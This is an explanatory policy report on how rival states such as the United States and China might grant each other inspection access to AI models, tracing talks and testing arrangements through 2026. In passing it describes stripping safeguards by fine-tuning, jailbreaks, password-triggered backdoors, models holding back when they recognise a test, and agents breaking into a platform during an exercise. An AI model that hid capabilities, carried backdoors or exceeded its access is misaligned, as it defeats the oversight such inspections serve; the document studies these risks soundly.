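# How Much Access to Their AI Models Rival States Would Grant Each Other

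## What does it mean to give a foreign state access to an AI model?

States that sign an agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may have to let one another examine their AI models. Arms-control treaties have imposed similar duties for decades, with inspectors visiting sites to count missiles. An AI model is harder to inspect, partly because "access" can take several forms. An inspector might read a report about the model, send it questions, or open and change the files that make it work, and each of these requires the owner to give up more than the one before. The owner is usually a private company, so a government that promises access often does not hold the model itself.

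The AI models in this report are computer programs whose behaviour comes almost entirely from a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which software feeds the model text and other data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run, alter and copy the model. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers only controlled use, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send an input to another and get back an output.

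Developers also fit most models with safeguards. These include filters, classifiers (smaller programs that sort inputs or outputs into permitted and forbidden), and training that makes the model refuse certain requests. A model that refuses to write attack software may still be able to write it once somebody removes the safeguards, so an examiner who wants to know what the model is capable of has to get past them.

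### Why examine a rival's model

The most obvious reason for a state to seek access to a rival's model is to check that the rival is keeping a promise. For example, two states might have agreed not to release any model that can break into computer networks unaided. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a state may want such rules to bind everyone because taking precautions alone weakens its own AI industry, and it may still face the same hazards from other states' systems. Even without an agreement, a state might want to assess a danger so that it can prepare its defences, or it may hope to learn that the rival's AI is less capable than it feared. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list both missed dangers and overestimates among the errors that fuller access reduces.

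To test the network promise, the inspecting side builds an imitation of a company's network, cuts it off from the internet, puts a marked file on an inner server and instructs the model to fetch it. If the model fetches the file, it can carry out at least that attack. If it fails, the inspectors learn much less, because a better-worded instruction, a longer run or the removal of a safeguard might have changed the result. Deeper access mainly gives them grounds for believing that a failure means the model can't carry out the attack. A state that wants reassurance therefore needs deeper access than one looking for danger, which can sometimes stop at shallow access if that reveals a danger.

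### The ladder of access

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave early definitions of them for AI. An examiner with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, one with grey-box access sees some of its internal workings, and one with white-box access sees all of them and can change them. The paper adds a separate class, outside-the-box access, for background such as code, training data and internal reports.

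At the lowest level of access, the inspected side hands over only documents. For the network question, these might be the results of the developer's own attack tests, a description of the safeguards and a signed statement that no worse results exist. Developers do make such statements; Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An inspector can judge from the documents whether the developer asked sensible questions and whether its account is consistent, but not whether the tests took place as described or how hard anyone tried to make the model succeed. Developers sometimes report only the results they obtained with safeguards on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Documents can also harm the inspected side by revealing useful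 techniques, capabilities or weaknesses. Full test transcripts, for example, can show how the developer builds the software that lets a model act in many steps, and where the safeguards fail.

With black-box access, the inspectors run the network test themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and works the same way whatever the model's internal design, which should suit two countries whose developers build models differently. Inspectors can run standard test sets, write trick inputs by hand, search for such inputs automatically, and try attacks first developed on an open-weight model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, gives as a sample finding that three weeks of API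 testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

That finding is rightly modest, because an audit of this kind, even one in which testers may switch some filters off, misses capabilities that take skill to draw out, systems that the developer has not disclosed, and any deliberate concealment. Casper and colleagues attribute part of this to the number of possible inputs. Testers can only try the ones they think relevant, which has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (inputs that defeat safeguards) and backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger). Missing a backdoor would be especially serious in a rival's model, which could fail every test of hacking ability and then attack networks for its owner when given a password. Inspectors also cannot separate a filter from the model behind it, so a refusal may be no evidence of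 what the model can do. Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output testing as its example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. This rung appeals to the inspected side, which gives away little beyond how capable its model is and any jailbreaks the inspectors find.

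Grey-box access gives inspectors more than the model's outputs but less than its full internals. One common form is access to a version of the model without its safeguards. If that version fails the network test, the failure is better evidence that the model lacks the ability. Another form is access to the reasoning trace, the working text that many models produce before an answer, which can help inspectors tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a true limit.

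Token probabilities help inspectors detect rare behaviour. A model writes in small pieces, or tokens, and calculates a probability for each candidate before choosing one. Suppose the attack depends on one short command, which the model would issue with probability *p* = 0.002. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 18 per cent for 100 runs, and inspectors would need roughly 1,500 runs to reach 95 per cent. With token probabilities, they can calculate *p* for a given situation almost at once. Inspectors could learn still more from limited fine-tuning, which is a little further training on data they supply. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training, and the same method could reveal a dormant skill at network attacks.

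Deeper access carries greater risks for the state that grants it. An outsider can use token probabilities to work out details of the model's architecture, such as the width of its internal layers. Charnock and colleagues also mention, as an extreme case, that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. This seems less extreme between rival states, since the inspectors work for a government that may have its own cyber units. Even with deeper access, the inspecting state still has to rely on the developer's good faith. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit that lasts months and combines grey-box access with staff interviews and internal records. It can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but it relies on the company not actively deceiving the auditors, which a rival government is unlikely to take for granted.

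White-box access lets the examiner inspect and modify the weights and the model's internal activity. The examiner can then calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would affect the output, and use them to compute a damaging input that a black-box tester would have to find by guessing. The examiner can also alter the internal activity directly or search it for traces of a particular skill or belief. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its user's politics. If no classifier can predict from the model's internal activity whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor has stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations would provide. The same reasoning applies to the network test. If the internal activity carries no sign of whether the model faces a real network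 or an imitation, it is much harder to believe that the model held back because it recognised a test.

These methods are imperfect, and nobody has shown that such thorough analysis scales to the largest systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026, so the evidence that such access is useful comes from models whose weights were already public.

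Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the examiner may run any procedure on the model but may not copy its weights. It makes more sense to treat this as white-box access with a ban on copying than as a very light form of grey-box access, as they do, because their own comparison of techniques shows that it permits every test full white-box access permits. The ban matters a great deal to the inspected state, because a rival with a copy can run the model, strip its safeguards and build on it indefinitely. It is also hard to design access that prevents copying. A small subset of the weights probably gives away little, but certain combinations of weights and internal activity may allow an examiner to reconstruct the model without receiving the file.

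The last level of access covers training data, code and computing infrastructure. Seeing the training data can help inspectors avoid overestimating a model's abilities. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in a graphics language, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that this is less impressive given how many similar animal drawings its training data may have contained. A model that gets through the imitation network might likewise have seen the solution before. Access to code and infrastructure can help inspectors check whether the developer has models it hasn't shown them. They can look for undeclared training runs by tracking how the developer's chips are used.

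The third of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance includes white-box access, years of continuous monitoring and this kind of accounting. They still think that a very sceptical party would not rely on the result where the stakes are very high. Their fourth level, which they connect with verifying cooperation between the United States and China, adds unannounced inspections and chips that give cryptographic proof of what they run. In January 2026 they judged this level infeasible for now, but thought it might become feasible in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. It would still miss evasion techniques that its designers had not imagined, and the inspected side would have shown a rival much of how it builds its models.

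Calling this a ladder simplifies things a little, since a state could share its training data but not its weights. But one kind of access does not make up for the lack of another. Even an evaluator with the full dataset would find some backdoors very hard to detect without access to the weights.

Researchers also use the labels differently. Charnock and colleagues classify model versions without safeguards and reasoning traces as black-box access. Brundage and colleagues count reasoning traces as grey-box and put versions without safeguards, along with custom fine-tuning, in the outside-the-box class. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records of tool use but sees no model internals. Two delegations could sign a text that grants "grey-box access" and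 understand it differently, so a workable text would have to list the specific kinds of access granted.

### Version, host, records and time

Depth is one dimension of access among several, and an inspected side that concedes depth can take much of it back through the others.

A state granting access can choose which version of its model to show. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* holds that black-box results are faithful to how a system behaves in practice, but that is true only if the inspectors tested the system its owner actually uses. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has an incentive to present one version for testing and deploy another. Versions can also differ for less sinister reasons, as when evaluators found that providers with overloaded servers had substituted weaker or compressed versions without notice. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International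 Agreements About AI Development* (2025), developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that can prove which software it is running, could in principle confirm that two models are identical. Determining whether one is a slightly altered copy of the other is harder, and the same paper expresses doubt that existing hardware is secure enough for use between states.

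Someone also has to host the test. Outside evaluators usually reach a closed model through an API on the developer's own servers, so the developer can record every question. In the network test, the inspected side would learn from those questions which attack methods the inspecting side knows and worries about, and what to prepare for. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and changed the engine's behaviour. They remark that an AI developer would not need to detect the test, since it usually knows when one is taking place. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no records, but it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify this.

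Bucknall and colleagues give the conflict a compact form. Let *P*ₘ be the information that the model's owner *M* wants to keep private, and *R*ₑ the information that the evaluator *E* needs from the owner; *P*ₑ and *R*ₘ are the same things the other way round. A mutual privacy problem exists when

*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅,

that is, when each side needs something that the other wants to hide. In the running case the first overlap might contain the model's internal activity. The second might contain the attack scripts, because the owner wants to see that the inspectors are keeping within the agreed bounds and the scripts are the very thing the inspectors want to protect.

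If the inspecting state hosted the test instead, it could keep its test scripts secret, but the other state would have to send it the model's weights. A neutral intermediary could host the test if the two governments could find one they both trusted. Sealed hardware might one day replace the intermediary, but early trials have covered only small systems, and one design revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

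Access can come before or after a model's release, and can last for days or months. Developers find pre-release access harder to grant. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. In a short window, testers mostly reuse old methods and seldom have time to build an imitation network around the model's particular strengths or rerun a test that broke. Deeper access usually takes longer to exploit, so a government could easily learn less from a week of white-box access than from two months of black-box access.

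Money is unlikely to prevent access. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level and several million dollars a year at the two highest. The obstacle is the risk of leaks, and the usual remedies come from commerce. Casper and colleagues propose technical barriers, secure rooms on the developer's premises and legal duties of confidentiality, which they think could together reduce the risk to about the level that a company already accepts from its own staff. To show that foreigners can carry out on-site inspections, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Legal duties would be harder to enforce between rival states, because a company can sue an auditor who leaks its secrets, but a state has no comparable court in which to sue a rival's intelligence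 service. Rival states would therefore have to rely almost entirely on the technical barriers and secure rooms.

### Equal access and balanced access

Without a court or a common government to enforce such a bargain, it holds mostly because each side can stop giving when the other does. The political scientist Robert Keohane examined this mechanism in *Reciprocity in International Relations* (*International Organization*, 1986), and in the abstract he distinguished two forms of it. Specific reciprocity is an exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners. In diffuse reciprocity, the parties define equivalence less strictly, may treat their partners as a group, and depend heavily on norms of obligation. He thought each form had its own liabilities. The distinction owes something to the sociologist Peter Blau, who contrasted social exchange, which creates loose and continuing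 obligations, with economic exchange, in which the parties specify the benefits precisely and need no trust.

Allies can accept diffuse reciprocity, in which one state opens a model to another this year and expects some unspecified help later. Rivals have few shared obligations to rely on, so a deal between them would probably have to specify how much access each side gives in return for the other's.

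"Equivalent value" can then mean either equal access or balanced access. Equal access gives both sides the same rights. Each might run the network test for 20 business days, with safeguards off, on the other's newest model. Both sides can easily check that they received what they were promised by counting days and going through a list of items, but the same right may be worth far more to one of them than to the other. Balanced access gives the two sides different rights of comparable worth. One state might answer black-box questions about a very capable model in return for white-box access to a weaker one. The two sides then have to agree on what each right is worth, although such rights have never had a market.

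In his notes, Keohane draws on work about patrons and clients to point out that a patron may give more goods than he receives, with the client's political deference making up the difference. Likewise, an exchange of access between unequal states could be balanced even if one side shows more, provided that side gets its return in something other than access.

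## What access have governments given one another so far?

The United States and China have announced no arrangement that lets either examine the other's AI models. They have agreed to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents, and the US Treasury Secretary expects them to exchange information on how to test models before release. The foreign officials known to have examined closed American models work for US allies, mainly the United Kingdom, and the companies gave them access voluntarily.

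### Washington and Beijing, 2024 to September 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The South China Morning Post (2024) reported that, before the meeting, an American official described it as an exchange of views on technical risks, expected no joint statement, and said it would not focus on technical collaboration or joint frontier research. Examining a model together would be technical collaboration, so access was probably not on the agenda.

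The meeting ended much as he had predicted, without decisions, deliverables or a joint statement, according to China-US Focus (2024). The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). The next president, Donald Trump, let the format lapse for a while. Talks planned for mid-September 2026 were the first official ones of his second term devoted exclusively to AI, according to Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*.

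The subject had come up again that May, when Trump visited Beijing. A few days after the visit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The same month, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and the lead American official on relations with China, told CNBC that he doubted the talks would happen if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He described a mostly one-way exchange, in which the United States would put in its own best practices and values and "then roll those out to the world".

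A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Chinese university, criticised China for not publicly setting out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, which left the Americans to shape many of the proposed items. The public record of what the two sides have discussed therefore comes disproportionately from Washington.

Bessent met Chinese officials again on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). On 25 September the White House published a fact sheet on the summit, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange was due by November.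 The two countries also agreed on a communication channel for incidents, which both governments announced, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to set up a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a model that acts by itself over many steps, gaining unauthorised access to websites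 or other online resources in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had recently broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise.

Even a working channel would not give either state access to the other's models. If an American AI agent broke into a hospital network in China, a useful warning would include the time, the systems affected and perhaps the method of entry. Chinese technicians would learn something about what the agent can do, as they would from studying any attack, but they could not question it, rerun it or test its other capabilities. They would also depend on the American company to notice the break-in and report it. Triolo thought that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, so even a short incident notice carries some of the leak risk of a full inspection.

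Some of the people closest to the talks want them to go no further. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. He thinks the United States leads but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talk of cooperation.

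### The November speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent came closest to discussing model access on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides expected to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" that developers have not yet released, and ways to make sure that people stay in charge of the technology. The wording comes from the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

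An expectation is weaker than a commitment. A testing practice is a method, such as a way to build an imitation network or a rule about how many attempts a model gets before testers record a failure. Two governments could exchange all their methods and still each test only their own companies' models. Sharing methods therefore gives less access than even sharing documents, which at least describe a particular model.

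Exchanging methods could still be useful. If both countries ran comparable tests, each could better interpret the results the other chose to disclose, and any later inspection agreement would need a shared procedure. But a government that shares its methods also reveals which attacks it knows about, as it does through its inspectors' questions. The safest methods to share are therefore those already in published research, which a rival can read without a treaty.

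In the same speech, Bessent said he wanted a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the fact sheet on the May summit, uses the phrase "fairness and reciprocity". Diplomats could cite either phrase to support equal access or balanced access. But both describe the whole relationship, including tariffs and farm purchases, and neither comes with a rule for valuing one side's disclosures against the other's.

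Three days after the speech, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent had not said whether the incident channel was operational. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of an Asia-Pacific summit. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when that report appeared. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks, but that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

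Trump went further the next day, telling reporters at the White House that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). When NBC asked him what minimal safeguards would involve, he replied that the two leaders had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report relayed in the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Bessent added that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks.

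It is unclear whether the Dialogue convened in November, as the White House had promised. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and he sat beside Trump there. But press accounts describe a conversation between the two presidents and mention no separate session at which officials or technical staff discussed testing. The governments kept to their timetable if that conversation counts as the promised exchange, but not, as far as is publicly known, if the Dialogue was supposed to bring evaluators together.

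Little seems to have followed by the end of the month. China's foreign ministry promised an action plan for the overall relationship but gave no details or timeline, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The presidents expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Meanwhile, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips through a rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A government that won't let a rival rent its chips is unlikely to give that rival close access to the models trained on them without a large return. A Chinese request for access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, had been refused.

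### What allies have obtained

Allies and rivals split over model testing at the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China signed the general declaration on the first day. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, including the United States, Britain and the European Union but not China, backed a statement on testing advanced models before and after release.

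Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States soon created a counterpart. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding. They planned to develop tests together, share information, explore staff exchanges, and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. The memorandum did not give Britain a right to access any American model.

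The companies, not the governments, supplied the access. Anthropic, an American company, gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart under the memorandum. Rival states would be uncomfortable with this arrangement, because the model's home government would have to wonder what the foreign institute had found but not reported.

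The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of the same model together, running separate but complementary tests of its abilities in biology, hacking and software development and of the strength of its safeguards. They gave Anthropic the findings before the model's release and published a joint report in November 2024, four weeks after the release. The American testers found that the model solved 32.5 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model, and that publicly known jailbreaks routinely got past its safeguards. In December the institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, which solved 45 per cent of the same challenges.

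The institutes got these results by giving the models questions and tasks, which amounts to black-box access, but with the advantage of testing before release. Scores from any black-box test are only lower bounds on what a model can do, and the institutes acknowledged that they had limited time and resources. These limits matter less between allies, because the British could ask to test the next model too and had no particular reason to suspect a trick.

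Access became deeper in 2025. That September, Anthropic described what it had given the British institute and the American one, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The list included prototype safeguards, versions of its models ranging from fully protected to unprotected, the scores its classifiers assigned to inputs, and internal documents on known weaknesses. OpenAI published a similar account the same month, saying it had supplied versions with certain safeguards removed and had let testers see the reasoning of its internal safety monitor. All of this is grey-box access, and some of it would be especially useful to an attacker.

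The companies also benefited from the testing. The British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and its engineers used them to make repairs. A developer that shows its safeguards to a friendly institute in effect gets skilled security work for free. With a rival's institute, the same arrangement could very easily go wrong, because the testers might report only some of the weaknesses they found and keep the rest for their own government, and the company would have no way to tell.

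AISI continued to test American models in 2026, in some cases with the developer's classifiers switched off. But deep access did not always come with much time. AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though it belongs to an allied government and had a long working relationship with the company.

Britain has given the United States no comparable set of models in return, because it has no independent developer on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic. It contributes expertise, staff and findings instead. Keohane would call this diffuse reciprocity, since neither country has worked out how much time with an unreleased model a report on its weaknesses is worth, or seems to have needed to. The arrangement is voluntary, so a company can narrow it at any time.

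A wider group of governments has practised testing models together without any of them having to grant access. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members included the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, began work in November 2024. Its first joint exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to compare how institutes measure general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The second tested two more open-weight models, from Google and the French company Mistral, with prompts in ten languages. In the third, in 2025, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking ability.

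The first two exercises were easy to agree on because they used models that any member, and China, could download. They tested whether institutes in different countries get the same result from the same model, and small differences in translation or scoring affected the results. An exchange of testing practices between Washington and Beijing could look roughly like this if it became practical. Both sides could run an agreed test on a model that neither needs to protect, so they could debate the method without disputes over secrets.

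### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Relationship | Access depth | Timing | Who opened the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks in Geneva, May 2024 | Rivals | None | Not applicable | Nobody |
| US–China incident channel, agreed September 2026 | Rivals | None; notices of incidents only | After an incident | Nobody |
| US–China exchange of testing practices, expected as of November 2026 | Rivals | None; methods only | Methods for use before release | Nobody |
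| US–UK joint test of upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Allies | Black-box | Before release | Anthropic |
| US–UK joint test of o1, 2024 | Allies | Black-box | Before release | OpenAI |
| UK tests of American models with safeguards removed or switched off, 2025 and 2026 | Allies | Grey-box | Before and after release | The developers |
| First two exercises of the institutes' network, 2024 and 2025 | Allies and partners | Prompts to open-weight models | After release | No permission needed |

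Allies have obtained black-box and grey-box access, often before release, while rivals have obtained none. No government in the table has had white-box access to another country's closed model. Two rival states that agreed on white-box inspection would be trying something that close allies have not publicly done.

Friendship alone does not explain the difference. Nearly all the deep access in the table went to one country's institute, which recruited skilled testers early and had something to offer the companies. Other American allies are publicly known to have obtained much less. The record also does not show what China would get if it offered something valuable in return, because neither government has publicly made such an offer.

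The table includes only what somebody chose to publish. Intelligence services may have other arrangements, and even AISI's first published results, in May 2024, identified five models only by the names of colours. Secrecy probably hides American concessions to China more than Chinese concessions to America. Trump announced joint guardrails before they had any content, so he would have had good reason to announce that China had opened a model to American inspectors. An American concession would have been much harder to defend at home, and if one exists, both governments would have good reasons to keep it quiet.

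## What access do the American and Chinese governments have to models at home?

A government that promises a rival three weeks of access to an unreleased model must first get the model from a company. If the company can refuse, the promise is worth little, and a company will resist giving foreigners more access than its own government gets. The government also needs to have tested the model itself, or it can't estimate what the rival's inspectors would find or how much harm a leak would do.

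The American government has skilled testers, but they see unreleased models only with the companies' permission. The Chinese government has broad legal power over its companies but no specialised body that could use that power to look for dangerous capabilities.

### The American testing agreements

The American government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

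According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may evaluate a model before and after its public release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including an unspecified number on models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so CAISI has grey-box access.

Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security, gives regular feedback. A developer that signs an agreement with a civilian standards institute should therefore expect people from the security agencies to see its model too.

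The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which the government needs when test questions contain secrets, for example about weapons. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a test there may require a copy of the weights on a machine inside the network. NIST did not say whether this has happened, who would control the machine or whether testers could inspect the weights. It also did not claim that CAISI had become the first outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model.

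All of this is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency and left out other frontier companies. Meta is still not among the five.

### A second route through the NSA

President Trump opened another route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.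 The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence or preclearance.

An unsigned draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Thirty calendar days is still far longer than the British institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about as long as is appropriate under the European Union's code.

In August the White House presented the resulting framework to leading companies but declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports some of the terms, based on sources and other press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, although one person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models appear to be exempt.

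Companies were reportedly told to submit a version as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes it harder to show the government one model and release another, but testing then happens when the company has the least time left to change anything. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees would have limited use of it. Companies often use unreleased models for their own work, so a full 30-day review could be expensive for them.

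The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. China would have a stronger objection, since it could not tell whether Washington held American models to the same standard it wanted for Chinese ones.

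The secrecy also limits the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects, because the American government's main measure of hacking ability is classified. American officials would have to declassify part of it or share older, less useful methods.

### A weakened testing centre

While the NSA gained a role, CAISI lost influence. The White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the three newest agreements and gave no explanation.

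Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about the reports in a letter released on 30 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The pause may not have covered everything, because NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, though American developers would have had little reason to object to that assessment.

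By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The news agency puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary by a specialist on China's economy and an AI policy researcher, gives a higher figure of $15 million, against almost $90 million for the British institute. On either figure, the United States, which has most of the leading developers, spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

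### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an external auditor, and to put a committee of independent board members in charge of the process.

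The accord gives the government no access to any model. It does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and it carries no penalties. Companies don't have to publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. An auditor who found that a model could break into networks would report to the company's board, and officials might never hear of it. Lee and Hedlin write that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have passed laws on incidents.

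The accord and the testing agreements also cover different companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, while Microsoft's chief executive attended the event without signing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft is one of CAISI's five testing partners, but Meta and Nvidia are not.

Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that January date. These deadlines make the accord more concrete, but they don't allow anyone in government to examine a model.

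Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), so its report should be due in about February 2027. Lee and Hedlin stress that the force is not a regulator, so someone else would have to turn its recommendations into binding rules. An executive order signed the same day as the accord replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. It puts no obligations on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026).

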